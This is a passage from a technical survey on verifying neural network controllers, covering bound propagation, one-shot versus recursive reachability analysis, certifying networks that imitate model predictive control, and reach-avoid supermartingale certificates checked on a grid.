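- Linear bounds replace the ReLU with (x + 1)/2 from above and, choosing α = 1, with x from below. The next state then lies between (x − 1)/2 and 0, which gives the exact range, −1 to 0.

In a deep network, the tightest version of this method works backwards from the output, substituting the bounding lines of one layer at a time until only the input remains. Each substitution uses the upper or lower line depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient. The calculation takes about as long as computing a gradient.

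*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows control engineers how to use α,β-CROWN, the leading tool of this kind. The tool accepts the plant and the controller as one function. It has bounding lines for products, quotients and trigonometric functions as well as the usual activations, so the plant doesn't have to be linear. If the first bounds are too loose, it splits the input box into parts and bounds each separately, processing tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. One of its rules splits the box along the variable for which the slope of the bounding line times the width of the box is largest, because that variable contributes most to the range of the bound. By default it keeps refining for up to 360 seconds, but users can stop it after a single pass.

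To bound the reachable set, the tutorial computes a box around the next state and repeats the calculation from that box. The result is sound over any number of steps, but the method does nothing to reduce the wrapping effect.

### Step by step or all at once

Because each step's output is the next step's input, t steps of a neural control loop form a single network about t times as deep. A verifier can enclose the output of this unrolled network directly, without computing a box at every step. *One-Shot Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Dynamical Systems* (Chen, Preciado and Fazlyab, 2022) calls this one-shot analysis and the step-by-step version recursive analysis. Other researchers call them symbolic and concrete, respectively.

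Whether one-shot analysis is tighter than recursive analysis depends on the verifier. Chen and colleagues prove that the one-shot set lies inside the recursive set if the verifier is separable. A separable verifier replaces each layer with constraints that link the layer's inputs to its outputs, with no auxiliary variables shared between layers. It then finds the smallest and largest values of each output that the constraints allow.

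The proof shows that the recursive analysis can't give a narrower range than the analysis of the unrolled network. If an assignment of values to the neurons satisfies all the constraints of the unrolled network, its state at each intermediate step lies in the box that the recursive analysis computed for that step, so the recursive analysis allows it too. The recursive analysis also allows other assignments, such as those that pass through an empty corner of a box, so it minimises and maximises over a larger set.

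Exact mixed-integer programs, which represent each ReLU with a binary variable, are separable, as are backward linear bound propagation and linear programs built from the ReLU's bounding lines. Forward propagation, which carries the lines from the input towards the output, isn't known to be separable. In a network model of an oscillator, Chen and colleagues found that unrolling with forward propagation gave larger boxes than the recursive analysis after only two steps.

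The main test used a cart that balances a pole. A network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons modelled the whole closed loop, plant and controller together, in steps of 0.05 seconds. The initial set was 0.2 metres wide in position and 0.07 radians wide in the pole's angle. With a linear-programming verifier, the recursive boxes became too large to be useful within eight steps, while the one-shot boxes remained informative for 30. The one-shot method was much slower, taking 161.3 seconds for eight steps compared with 3.1 seconds for the recursive method.

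Unrolling can't make up for bounds that are too loose within each layer. Chen and colleagues used backward linear bound propagation on another model of the cart, with separate networks for the controller and for part of the plant. Over three steps, one-shot analysis gave tighter boxes than step-by-step analysis but took 2.22 seconds instead of 1.01. After three steps, both analyses were too conservative to use. A disturbance of up to 0.05 in each state variable at every step added to the uncertainty.

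Using a more detailed shape for each set also narrows the gap between recursive and one-shot analysis. For the oscillator, recursive analysis came closer to one-shot analysis when each set had eight faces instead of four, because the sets contained less empty space. Chen and colleagues suggest unrolling as many steps as time and memory allow.

### Searching the unrolled loop with estimated constants

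Zhang, Ruan and Xu (2023), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, also work with the unrolled loop. Their tool, DeepNNC, treats the state at time t as a black-box function φ of the initial state and searches for its minimum and maximum. It runs a separate search from the original initial set for each time of interest, so no box passes from one step to the next and the wrapping effect can't build up.

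The search relies on a Lipschitz constant. Suppose there is one uncertain initial variable, and that DeepNNC has simulated the loop from two neighbouring values a and b. If l is a Lipschitz constant of φ between them, φ can't fall below

R = (φ(a) + φ(b))/2 − l·(b − a)/2

in that interval. DeepNNC finds the interval with the lowest R, runs a new simulation at the point where the two limiting lines meet, and repeats until R is within a tolerance of the lowest simulated value. With several uncertain variables, it nests one search inside another.

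Zhang and colleagues use Gronwall's inequality to prove that φ has a finite Lipschitz constant. Over one control period of length δ, deviations grow by a factor of at most (1 + L_u L_π δ)·e^(L_x δ), where L_x and L_u are now the plant's continuous-time constants. The resulting constant would be sound for the search but very large. With L_x = 1, L_u L_π = 1 and δ = 0.1, it is about 17,000 after 50 periods.

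DeepNNC replaces this constant with an estimate, the steepest slope between neighbouring simulated points multiplied by a safety factor r > 1. The estimate is guaranteed to exceed the true constant only in the limit of infinitely many points. Under the paper's soundness theorem, the search can stop at any moment and still return an enclosure, but the proof assumes that l is a valid constant. If φ is 0 at both ends of the initial range and dips to −1 in the middle, the slope between the ends is 0, so the estimated constant is 0 whatever the safety factor. R is then 0, and the published stopping rule ends the search with a minimum of 0 instead of −1. DeepNNC's sets are therefore good estimates but not sound bounds, for the same reason that a discrepancy function learned from simulations isn't sound.

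They are still useful as a reference. Zhang and colleagues compared their areas with those found by a search over 1,000 initial states and by tools that do return sound sets. The table gives each area as a multiple of the area found by the search.

| Benchmark | DeepNNC | Verisig 2.0 | ReachNN* | Time, DeepNNC | Time, Verisig 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, sigmoid network | 25.6 | 69 | 479 | 0.45 s | 47 s |
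| 2, sigmoid network | 2.1 | 9.1 | 20 | 0.50 s | 7 s |
| 5, sigmoid network | 2.0 | 2.1 | 57 | 0.70 s | 190 s |
| 5, tanh network | 2.7 | 3.0 | 61 | 0.71 s | 179 s |
| 6, sigmoid network | 1.8 | 1.8 | 40 | 3.62 s | 83 s |
| 6, tanh network | 1.8 | 2.0 | 51 | 3.65 s | 70 s |

Some of the excess probably comes from the difference in shape. DeepNNC finds a range for each variable, which gives a box, while the search area is the area of the convex hull of the points. A box around a thin diagonal set can be many times larger than the set even if every side of the box touches it, which may explain the ratio of 25.6 in the first row.

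In the last four rows, giving up the proof made DeepNNC about 20 to 270 times faster than Verisig 2.0, but Verisig 2.0's areas were only 5 to 11% larger. On the first two benchmarks, Verisig 2.0's sets were 2.7 and 4.3 times as large as DeepNNC's.

The number of simulations grows quickly with the number of uncertain variables because of the nesting. In an aircraft model with 12 states, six of them uncertain, Zhang and colleagues shrank the uncertain ranges to a tenth of their original width. They concluded that the aircraft leaves its safe range within two seconds. An "unsafe" result like this is more reliable than a "safe" one, because a single simulated trajectory that leaves the range is enough to establish it without a Lipschitz constant.

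### Taylor models and shrink wrapping

Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN* both use Taylor models, which track how the current state depends on the initial state without unrolling the loop. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval, called the remainder, that contains the difference between the true function and the polynomial (Le, McCandless and colleagues, 2026, *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*). For a control loop, the polynomial is a function of the initial state, and each time step updates its coefficients.

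For the rotating square, the polynomial is linear and exact, so the remainder is zero and the set never grows. In a nonlinear loop, the remainder includes terms above the degree limit and the error from approximating the network. Multiplying two Taylor models also multiplies each remainder by the range of the other model's polynomial.

The remainder is itself a box, so the wrapping effect enlarges it. In the rotating example, a remainder with an initial half-width of one millionth grows by a factor of √2 per step and reaches about 1 after 40 steps. Shrink wrapping counters this by moving the remainder into the polynomial. If a variable is x plus a remainder of ±0.1, with x between −1 and 1, then 1.1x covers the same range with no remainder. Absorbing the remainder may enlarge the set slightly, but the error then rotates with the set instead of wrapping at each step.

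Le and colleagues apply the method to controllers that choose each input by running a few steps of gradient descent on a cost function, not to neural networks. They treat every gradient step as a step of the system, which makes the horizon much longer. Over five seconds, at ten control decisions a second, a quadcopter model requires 250 gradient steps (five per decision) and a cart-pole model requires 400 (eight per decision). For the cart-pole, a single component of the gradient is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator. Their algorithm shrink-wraps the physical state and the controller's internal state separately, which replaces one large problem with two smaller ones. They use it to verify that both systems reach a small box around the target from a range of initial states.

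High-degree polynomials have too many coefficients for large systems, and their varying size makes them poorly suited to graphics processors. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, therefore keep only the linear terms in the state and, optionally, products of the state with time, and put everything else into the remainder. Their tool, DiffReach, uses these reduced Taylor models for the plant and linear bound propagation for the network. Both describe a quantity as a linear function plus an error, so the tool can pass a set from the plant to the controller without first turning it into a box.

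The number of coefficients then grows with the square of the number of states, rather than with the cube as in a full quadratic model. Shen and Chou applied DiffReach to systems with up to 72 dimensions and to a real robot pushing a T-shaped block. They also penalise the size of the reachable set during training, which pushes the network towards behaviour that DiffReach can bound tightly.

### Forward and backward sets

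One-shot and recursive analysis can be combined. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, unroll the loop for several steps, enclose the result in a box, and repeat from that box. To prove that the loop avoids an unsafe set, they also shorten the forward analysis by computing backward sets, which together contain all states that could enter the unsafe set within the last few steps. The loop is safe if no forward set touches the unsafe set and the last forward set doesn't touch any backward set.

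For a 50-step problem, FABRIC analyses 47 steps forward and three backward. It divides the forward steps into four runs of ten and one of seven, so it replaces the set with a new starting box only four times. The wrapping effect can therefore enlarge the set at far fewer points.

To prove that the loop reaches a goal, the backward set must contain only states that are certain to reach it, so FABRIC underapproximates the set instead of overapproximating it. The most successful variant samples states, keeps those that end in the goal, and fits a large box inside their convex hull. A sound forward analysis then checks the whole box, because the samples alone don't prove that every state in it reaches the goal.

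The test systems come from the ARCH competition, where developers run their verification tools on shared benchmarks. The competition has a category for neural network controllers. Akinwande and colleagues trained their own controllers to imitate model predictive control, so their run times aren't comparable with those of competition entries. The table shows the results for the largest controllers, which have twice as many neurons as the competition's. Forward analysis alone proves both properties in one run, but FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

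| System | States | Steps | Forward only | FABRIC, reach the goal | FABRIC, avoid the unsafe set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA (a cart with an actuator) | 4 | 20 | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Unicycle (a simple car) | 4 | 50 | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Attitude (a rotating aircraft) | 6 | 10 | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

FABRIC helped most on the longest horizon. For the car, checking both properties together took 793 seconds, about a quarter of the time for forward analysis alone. For the aircraft, it took about twice as long as forward analysis alone, which itself took two hours for ten steps. The solver represents every ReLU with a binary variable and encloses the plant's nonlinear terms between piecewise linear bounds, which is precise but slow.

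Backward sets vary widely in size. A backward calculation starts with almost no information about the previous state, so its first bounds must hold over the whole operating range and are loose. Akinwande and colleagues tighten them iteratively. They compute a backward set, recompute the bounds on the plant and the network over that set, and then compute the set again. For the aircraft over five steps, this cut the volume from 25,700 to 125, compared with 373,000 for HyBReach-MILP, an earlier tool that often ran out of time.

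Volume ratios make such differences look larger than they are. In six dimensions, a volume ratio of 2,984 corresponds to boxes about 3.8 times as wide on each side. For the car with the smallest controller, the refined set was 46 times smaller in volume than the earlier tool's set, but only about 2.6 times narrower on each side. These ratios don't measure absolute tightness, because the true backward sets are unknown.

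## A network that imitates model predictive control

Some neural controllers are trained to copy an existing controller that provably stabilises the plant. The original loop already tolerates some disturbance, so the proof only needs to show that the difference between the network and the original controller stays within that tolerance.

### Solving an optimisation problem at every step

At every sampling instant, model predictive control (MPC) measures the state and finds the sequence of inputs for the next N steps that minimises a predicted cost while keeping the states and inputs within their limits. It applies only the first input, then solves a new problem at the next instant. The cost is usually a weighted sum of squared deviations from a target. If the plant is also linear and the limits are linear inequalities, each problem is a quadratic program, and under standard design choices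 the closed loop converges to the target.

Solving such a problem can take longer than one sampling period. *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Schwan, Jones and Kuhn, 2022) gives the example of a power converter that needs 10,000 decisions a second from a cheap microcontroller. An alternative is to compute the whole control law in advance. For a linear plant, the law divides the state space into polyhedra and applies one affine formula in each, but the number of polyhedra can grow exponentially. *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021) tried this on six systems of masses joined by springs and dampers. The law for the first system had 2,235 polyhedra, and adding a second input raised the number to 9,161. For the other four systems, the calculation did not finish within an hour.

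A ReLU network is also piecewise affine, takes a fixed time to evaluate, and can learn from examples of states and the inputs that MPC computed for them. However, the stability proof for the MPC law does not cover a network trained to imitate it.

### The imitation error as a disturbance

Let e(x) = u_NN(x) − u_MPC(x) be the difference between the network's input and the original controller's. With a linear plant, the loop under the network is

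x⁺ = Ax + B·u_MPC(x) + B·e(x),

which is the MPC loop with an added disturbance. The original feedback stays in the equation, so its stabilising effect isn't lost, and only the error counts as hostile.

Far from the target, the proof needs only a limit on the error's size. Let V(x) be the optimal cost from state x. Under MPC, each step multiplies V by at most some γ below 1. An error of size at most ē can raise V by at most L_V·s·ē, where L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V and s accounts for B and the choice of norms. So V still falls wherever it exceeds a level b, provided that

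ē < (1 − γ)b/(s·L_V).

The state then reaches the set where V ≤ b, but it may never settle at the target, because a small constant error would keep pushing it away. To prove convergence, Fabiani and Goulart also require the error to shrink as the state approaches the target.

### The Gronwall threshold and its slack

Near the target, no limits are active and the MPC law is linear, u = Kx. The loop matrix M = A + BK satisfies ‖M^k‖ ≤ Cλ^k for some decay rate λ < 1 and a constant C that allows for transient growth. Suppose that e(0) = 0 and that the error has Lipschitz constant L_e in this region, so that ‖B·e(x)‖ ≤ s·L_e‖x‖. Writing out k steps gives

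‖x(k)‖ ≤ Cλ^k‖x(0)‖ + s·C·L_e Σ λ^(k−j−1)‖x(j)‖,

where the sum runs over j from 0 to k − 1. Dividing by λ^k and writing v(k) for ‖x(k)‖/λ^k turns this into

v(k) ≤ C·v(0) + a Σ v(j), with a = s·C·L_e/λ.

A discrete version of Gronwall's inequality now applies. Call the right-hand side R(k). Moving from k to k + 1 adds a·v(k), which is at most a·R(k), so R grows by a factor of at most 1 + a per step. Hence v(k) ≤ C(1 + a)^k v(0), and multiplying by λ^k gives

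‖x(k)‖ ≤ C(λ + s·C·L_e)^k ‖x(0)‖.

The loop therefore converges if L_e < (1 − λ)/(s·C).

Fabiani and Goulart take one more step and replace 1 + a with the larger e^a. Convergence then requires λe^a < 1, which gives their threshold:

L_e < −λ ln λ/(s·C).

The product in the printed proof contains a stray sum, but the threshold is correct. The two thresholds have the same denominator, so comparing their numerators shows how much the exponential worsens the threshold.

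| Decay rate λ | 1 − λ | −λ ln λ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.095 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 3.9 |

For a slow loop the difference is negligible. For a very fast one, the exponential reverses the expected pattern, so a loop with λ = 0.1 appears to tolerate less error than one with λ = 0.5. However, a loop that satisfies the decay bound with λ = 0.1 also satisfies it with λ = 1/e ≈ 0.37 and the same C, where the numerator reaches its maximum of 0.37. With that adjustment, the exponential reduces the tolerated error by at most a factor of e ≈ 2.7.

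The threshold with 1 − λ can't be improved for the one-state loop x⁺ = λx + e, because the error e = (1 − λ)x gives x⁺ = x and keeps the state constant. If the error has the opposite sign, the loop converges whenever L_e is below 1 + λ, but a Lipschitz constant doesn't depend on the sign.

### Networks that fail the test and work anyway

Fabiani and Goulart computed both error measures for their six systems and then simulated each network from 1,000 initial states. The last column below gives the order of magnitude of the average relative increase in cost compared with MPC.

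| System | Largest error | Tolerance | Lipschitz constant of the error | Threshold | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.002 | 1.52 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 10^−6 |
| b | 0.007 | 1.78 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 10^−7 |
| c | 0.283 | 1 | 1.49 | 0.14 | 10^−5 |
| d | 0.009 | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 10^−7 |
| e | 0.007 | 0.71 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 10^−4 |
| f | 0.031 | 0.47 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 10^−5 |

Systems c and f miss the Lipschitz threshold by factors of about 11 and 8, yet their trajectories nearly coincide with those of MPC. System e passes most easily but has the largest extra cost. The tolerance on the size of the error is loose here. The inputs never exceed 1, so a network that always returned zero would meet it in systems a and b. This is plausible because the dampers bring the masses to rest without any control. Fabiani and Goulart numerically estimated some of the constants used to set the tolerances,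 so the certificates are only as reliable as those estimates.

Schwan and colleagues tested the method on a plant that doesn't come to rest by itself, a double integrator with inputs between −1 and 1. They trained networks of many sizes on 1,000 samples of the MPC law and calculated three limits:

- An error below 0.1673 guarantees that every trajectory starting in the set V ≤ 180 ends up in some neighbourhood of the target.
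- An error below 0.0010 guarantees that it reaches the much smaller set V ≤ 1.1, where the MPC law is linear.
- From there, a Lipschitz constant below 0.0436 guarantees convergence to the target.

The larger networks met the first limit. None met the second, and the Lipschitz constants of the errors were generally orders of magnitude above the third. The method could therefore show that the larger networks bring the state near the target, but it couldn't prove convergence for any of them.

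The second limit is hard to meet partly because of the formula. The two tolerances differ by a factor of 167, close to the ratio of the levels, 180/1.1 ≈ 164, as happens when a single constant L_V covers the whole large set. But V is much flatter near the target, so a smaller constant would suffice there. If V were quadratic throughout, using a separate constant at each level would relax the tolerance of 0.0010 to about 0.013.

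The third limit can be checked by hand. With the published weights, the linear law is u ≈ −0.58x₁ − 1.55x₂, where x₁ is the position and x₂ the velocity. Input errors of size at most 1 cannot push the position more than 1.73 or the velocity more than 2 from their undisturbed values. If the error is at most L_e times the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|, the loop therefore converges when 2L_e < 1. It no longer converges with the error e = 0.58x₁, which cancels all the feedback from position. The true threshold is between 0.50 and 0.58, so 0.0436 is 11 to 13 times too strict. The exponential accounts for little of this. With the best choice of λ and C, Fabiani and Goulart's formula would give 0.113, and the version with 1 − λ would give 0.154. Most of the remaining gap comes from replacing the powers of M with Cλ^k, which discards their directions.

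These networks would probably have failed even with the true threshold, since a constant a hundred times 0.0436 is about 4.4. Training fits the values of the MPC law but not its slopes, so a network can stay very close to the law while oscillating steeply around it over short distances. The Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest oscillation anywhere in the region. The derivation above needs only a bound on the ratio ‖e(x)‖/‖x‖, which is a weaker requirement.

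### Exact verification with binary variables

Schwan and colleagues' alternative checks directly whether the optimal cost falls at every step under the network. They search for the state x in a chosen region that minimises

V(x) − V(x⁺) − ε‖x‖², with x⁺ = Ax + B·u_NN(x),

for a small positive ε. If the minimum is not negative, V falls everywhere in the region. The loop then converges from every state in some neighbourhood of the target, provided that the network outputs exactly zero there.

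To hand this search to a solver, they write the network as linear inequalities with binary variables. Take a neuron z = max(0, a) whose input a lies between p < 0 and q > 0, and give it a variable β that must be 0 or 1:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ a, z ≤ qβ, z ≤ a − p(1 − β).

The second and fourth inequalities force z = a if β = 1, and the first and third force z = 0 if β = 0, so the inequalities describe the neuron exactly. The MPC law can be encoded the same way, because at the optimum of a quadratic program each inequality constraint either holds with equality or has a multiplier of zero, and one binary variable can record which. The solver can therefore treat the plant, the network and the optimal cost as a single problem, which preserves every cancellation between them.

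This check proved convergence for the double integrator even with very small networks that had failed the weakest of the three Lipschitz-based limits. It failed only for networks with one hidden layer of 8 to 12 neurons, and Schwan and colleagues attribute those failures to chance in training. A failed check doesn't prove instability, because the loop might converge even if V occasionally rises.

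For the power converter, the direct check proved stability even though one approximate controller had a largest error of 0.24 on an input that ranges from 0 to 1. The error peaked at zero current and a voltage near its upper limit, where it evidently did little harm. A test that uses only the worst-case error requires that error to be small enough to be harmless at the most sensitive state, even if it occurs elsewhere.

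Exact methods take computing time because every neuron and every inequality in the MPC problem adds a binary variable. The solution time rose exponentially with the number of layers and of neurons per layer. The number of states matters only indirectly, for instance through their limits. Fabiani and Goulart use a similar encoding for their two error measures. For networks with 41 to 73 neurons, finding the largest error took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes. The direct check is also non-convex, because it subtracts one quadratic cost from another, but it ran faster than the search for the largest error on larger networks. Both methods require a piecewise affine network and a linear or piecewise affine plant. Sampling avoids these restrictions, but Schwan and colleagues cite a problem of similar size to theirs that took about 500 hours to verify with a probability of only 99%. *Learning the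 NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) reduces the conservatism of sampling-based tests with an inequality that accounts for the variance of the results.

The region in which convergence holds is harder to determine. For the converter, Schwan and colleagues computed an outer limit with mixed-integer programs, but they describe their inner estimate, which relies on a Lipschitz constant of the network, as "very conservative".

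### Building the tolerance into the original controller

Engineers can also choose the tolerance first. Robust MPC plans with tightened limits, so that the real state stays within the original limits despite any disturbance up to a chosen size. Schwan and colleagues designed such a controller for the converter with a tolerance of 0.1 on the input. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons to copy it and found that the largest error was 0.073. Because this error is below the tolerance, it proves that the network respects the limits and brings the state into a small set around the target, where a linear controller can take over.

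In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) extend the idea to nonlinear plants, for which the exact encoding is unavailable. They bound the error at any state x from the error at a nearby training point x*:

‖e(x)‖ ≤ ‖e(x*)‖ + (L_MPC + L_NN)‖x − x*‖.

The main example is a chemical reactor with four state variables. The error limit is 0.05, a tenth of the input range, with 0.01 of it reserved for error at the training points. With Lipschitz constants L_MPC = 3.15 and L_NN = 3.5, every state must lie within 0.006 of a training point, which required 6.4 million points. Over 16,000 evaluations in simulation, the largest error was 0.00086, 58 times smaller than the certified limit. The largest error at the training points was higher, 0.0014, so the tightness ratio is at most 36.

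Adding the two Lipschitz constants causes much of this slack. The sum allows for a network that rises steeply where the MPC law falls steeply, but a good copy has nearly the same slope as the MPC law almost everywhere. Fabiani and Goulart avoid this by computing the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the network and the MPC law. In four dimensions, a constant ten times smaller would reduce the number of training points by a factor of about 10,000. The guarantee also depends on L_MPC, which Alsmeier and colleagues estimated from slopes at 10,000 points but did not prove.

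Robust MPC has its own slack, since its planner must allow for errors that accumulate over the horizon. Alsmeier and colleagues bound the accumulated deviation after n steps by

(L_x^n − 1)/(L_x − 1) · (L_u·ē + δ),

where δ bounds the other disturbances. This is the discrete counterpart of the disturbance term in Gronwall's inequality. For a drone moving vertically, with L_x = 1.05 and an allowed thrust error of 3 newtons, the bound reaches 9.41 after 29 steps. Subtracting that margin at both ends removes 31% of the permitted altitude range and 37% of the velocity range. In fact, a constant error of 3 newtons for 29 steps shifts the altitude by about 3 metres and the velocity by about 4.4 metres per second. The plant's actual Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm is about 1.025, and using it would lower the bound to 6.4.

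The drone's certified error was 3, much closer to the largest error found, which was 1.92. This network imitated its controller less accurately, and its error at the training points took up most of the allowed error. A low tightness ratio can therefore result from an inaccurate network as well as from a good bound.

Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, avoid this kind of tightening by bounding how far the cost of the network's plan exceeds the optimal cost. The plan must first satisfy the constraints. In their example with two water tanks, a correction procedure raised the share of plans that did so from 39% to 99.9%. Their bound on the cost comes from samples and may fail at a small proportion of states, so they note that it doesn't establish stability by itself.

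### A transformer that imitates optimal control

The perturbation argument also applies to much larger networks. *Generalizable Optimal Control with Transformers* (Bin Mohaya, AL-Sunni and colleagues, 2026) certifies a transformer that imitates the linear quadratic regulator, the optimal controller for a linear plant with a quadratic cost and no constraints. The transformer receives recent states and the cost weights but no model of the plant. The tests covered 28 kinds of system and used separately fine-tuned copies of the transformer for the 13 that were absent from the original training.

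They prove that if the error never exceeds c_e within a region, and the region is large enough compared with c_e, the trajectory stays within a fixed multiple of c_e of the optimal one. For the one-state loop x⁺ = 0.5x + e, their formula gives a multiple of 2.11, slightly above the true worst case of 2. The bound is loose because of c_e, which they set to the largest output the network could produce plus the largest input the optimal controller could require, suitably scaled. Better training therefore doesn't lower it. They did not evaluate this bound for any of the 28 systems.

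The numerical certificates are statistical and apply to the controller's cost. For a linear plant, any controller's excess cost is essentially a weighted sum of its squared errors. Bin Mohaya and colleagues set a threshold at the largest relative excess cost in 200 simulations, then counted how often 1,000 new simulations exceeded it.

| System | Certified threshold | Median observed | Largest observed | Limit on the exceedance probability (95% confidence) |
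|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 4.8 × 10^−6 | 1.1 × 10^−6 | 5.4 × 10^−6 | 2.4% |
| Double integrator | 0.031 | 0.0006 | 0.033 | 0.6% |
| Inverted pendulum | 11 | 0.044 | 62 | 1.2% |

Twenty of the 28 systems had thresholds below 0.1, so the cost was at most 10% above the optimum in all but a small fraction of runs. The certificates cover 500 time steps and starting states drawn from a specified distribution. In all three rows, the largest observed value exceeds the certified threshold. The certificates allow this because they limit how often a run may exceed the threshold but not by how much. For the inverted pendulum, the highest cost in any run was 63 times the optimum, while the median was 4% above the optimum.

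## Certificates checked on a grid of states

The transformer's certificates limit how often a run fails when its starting state comes from a known distribution. For loops with random disturbances, a reach-avoid supermartingale gives a stronger guarantee that, from every state in the initial set, the loop reaches its target without first entering the unsafe set with probability at least ρ, with no time limit. Checking such a certificate on a grid requires Lipschitz constants, but only for a single step, so they don't compound over time. Loose constants instead increase the number of states to check.

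### A function that falls on average

Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced this certificate for loops of the form x⁺ = f(x, π(x), ω), where f now gives the next state and ω is a random disturbance with a known distribution. The certificate is a continuous function V that gives every state a number of zero or more and meets three conditions:

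- V is at most 1 at every initial state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) at every unsafe state.
- At every state x outside the target where V(x) is at most 1/(1 − ρ), the average of V over the possible next states is lower than V(x) by at least some fixed ε > 0.

The name comes from probability theory, where a supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value.

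We can show that these conditions are enough by stopping each run when it enters the target or when V reaches 1/(1 − ρ). Until then, V falls by at least ε per step on average. It starts at 1 or less and can't go below zero, so a run stops after at most 1/ε steps on average. The average value of V when runs stop is at most 1. If more than a fraction 1 − ρ of runs stopped because V reached 1/(1 − ρ), those runs alone would push this average above 1. At least a fraction ρ therefore stop in the target, and they can't have passed through an unsafe state, because V is at least 1/(1 − ρ) there and they would have stopped.

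A one-dimensional random walk makes a simple example. At each step the state x falls by 1 with probability 3/4 and rises by 1 with probability 1/4. It starts between 0 and 1, the target is x ≤ 0 and the unsafe set is x ≥ 10. Take V(x) = 2^(x−1), which is at most 1 at the start and at least 512 in the unsafe set. The average of V after one step is

(3/4)·V(x)/2 + (1/4)·2V(x) = 0.875·V(x),

so V falls on average everywhere. The probability of reaching 10 before 0 is therefore at most 1/512, and ρ is 99.8%. The true probability from x = 1 is 1 in 29,524, so this certificate overstates the risk by a factor of 58. Replacing the 2 with a number just below 3 brings the bound close to 1 in 19,683. The choice of V determines how good the guarantee is, and the Lipschitz constants determine how hard it is to check.

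### From grid points to all states

If V and the controller are both neural networks, nobody can work out the average by hand as above, so the verifier divides the state space into cells and checks a stricter condition at the centre of each. Let x̃ be a centre and x any state within τ of it, where τ is the mesh size. Distances here are in the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute differences between entries.

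1. The controller's inputs at x and x̃ differ by at most L_π τ, so state and input together differ by at most (L_π + 1)τ.
2. For any given disturbance, the next states differ by at most L_f(L_π + 1)τ, where L_f is the plant's Lipschitz constant in state and input together.
3. The values of V at those next states differ by at most Kτ, where K = L_V L_f (L_π + 1) and L_V is the Lipschitz constant of V.

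The last bound holds for every disturbance, so it also holds for the average. If the average of V after one step from x̃ is more than Kτ below the lowest value of V in the cell, then V falls on average from every state in the cell.

Žikelić and colleagues bounded the lowest value in the cell by V(x̃) − L_V τ, which adds another L_V to K. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, bound that value with interval arithmetic, which is usually tighter. Both groups also have to bound the average. They divide the range of disturbances into pieces (144 in most of Badings and colleagues' two-dimensional tests), take an upper bound on V for each piece, and weight each bound by the probability of its piece. This adds some slack unrelated to K.

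Using separate Lipschitz constants for the plant's state and input lowers K. One of Badings and colleagues' test systems is a pendulum whose next state changes by at most 1.79 per unit of state and 8.4 per unit of input. A single constant for both has to be 8.4. The pendulum controllers that they verified at 99.9999% had an average L_π of 0.47, so the single constant gives L_f(L_π + 1) = 12.3. Separate constants give the familiar one-step factor L_x + L_u L_π = 1.79 + 8.4 × 0.47 = 5.7, which is less than half as large. This factor still does not account for any cancellation between the plant and the controller.

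In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) earlier used the same kind of grid for Lyapunov functions, which are zero at an equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and fall at every step rather than on average. Part of their plant was unknown, so they estimated it from measurements with a statistical model that also gave confidence intervals. At each grid point x, the upper end of the interval for the next value of the Lyapunov function v had to lie below v(x) − L_v(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1)τ. In simulation, they trained a small network to balance a pendulum and enlarged its certified region with 50 measurements, without the pendulum falling. To make this practical, they used local Lipschitz constants for v, which keeps the guarantee. They also narrowed the confidence intervals, which weakens the guarantee because the intervals then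 hold with high probability at any single state, but not at every state simultaneously.

On any fixed grid, the check for a Lyapunov function v fails at every grid point closer to the equilibrium than (L_f(L_π + 1) + 1)τ, however well the controller works. This is because v is zero at the equilibrium, so it is at most L_v‖x‖ at x and can't decrease by more than that. A reach-avoid supermartingale avoids this problem because it doesn't have to decrease inside the target.

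### High probabilities and logarithms

V has to climb from at most 1 in the initial set to at least 1/(1 − ρ) in the unsafe set. If D is the shortest distance between these sets, then

L_V ≥ (1/(1 − ρ) − 1)/D.

For the pendulum, D is 0.3. L_V must be at least 13 for a required probability of 80%, and at least 3.3 million for 99.9999%. A better method of computing Lipschitz constants cannot reduce these values, because they are lower bounds on the true constant.

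Badings and colleagues therefore train a network U to represent the logarithm of V. The conditions become U ≤ 0 at initial states, U ≥ ln(1/(1 − ρ)) at unsafe states, and

ln(average of e^U after one step) ≤ U(x) − ε

at the other states where V had to fall. If U meets these conditions, then e^U is a reach-avoid supermartingale. The smallest possible Lipschitz constant for U is ln(1/(1 − ρ))/D. For the pendulum this is 5.4 at 80% and 46 at 99.9999%.

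The grid check works almost the same way here. Moving from x̃ to another state in the cell raises U at the next state by at most Kτ, where K now includes the Lipschitz constant of U, so e^U grows by at most a factor of e^(Kτ). This bound is the same for every disturbance, so the average of e^U also grows by at most that factor, and the logarithm of the average rises by at most Kτ. The verifier must therefore check that the logarithm of the average at x̃, plus Kτ, is less than the lowest value of U in the cell.

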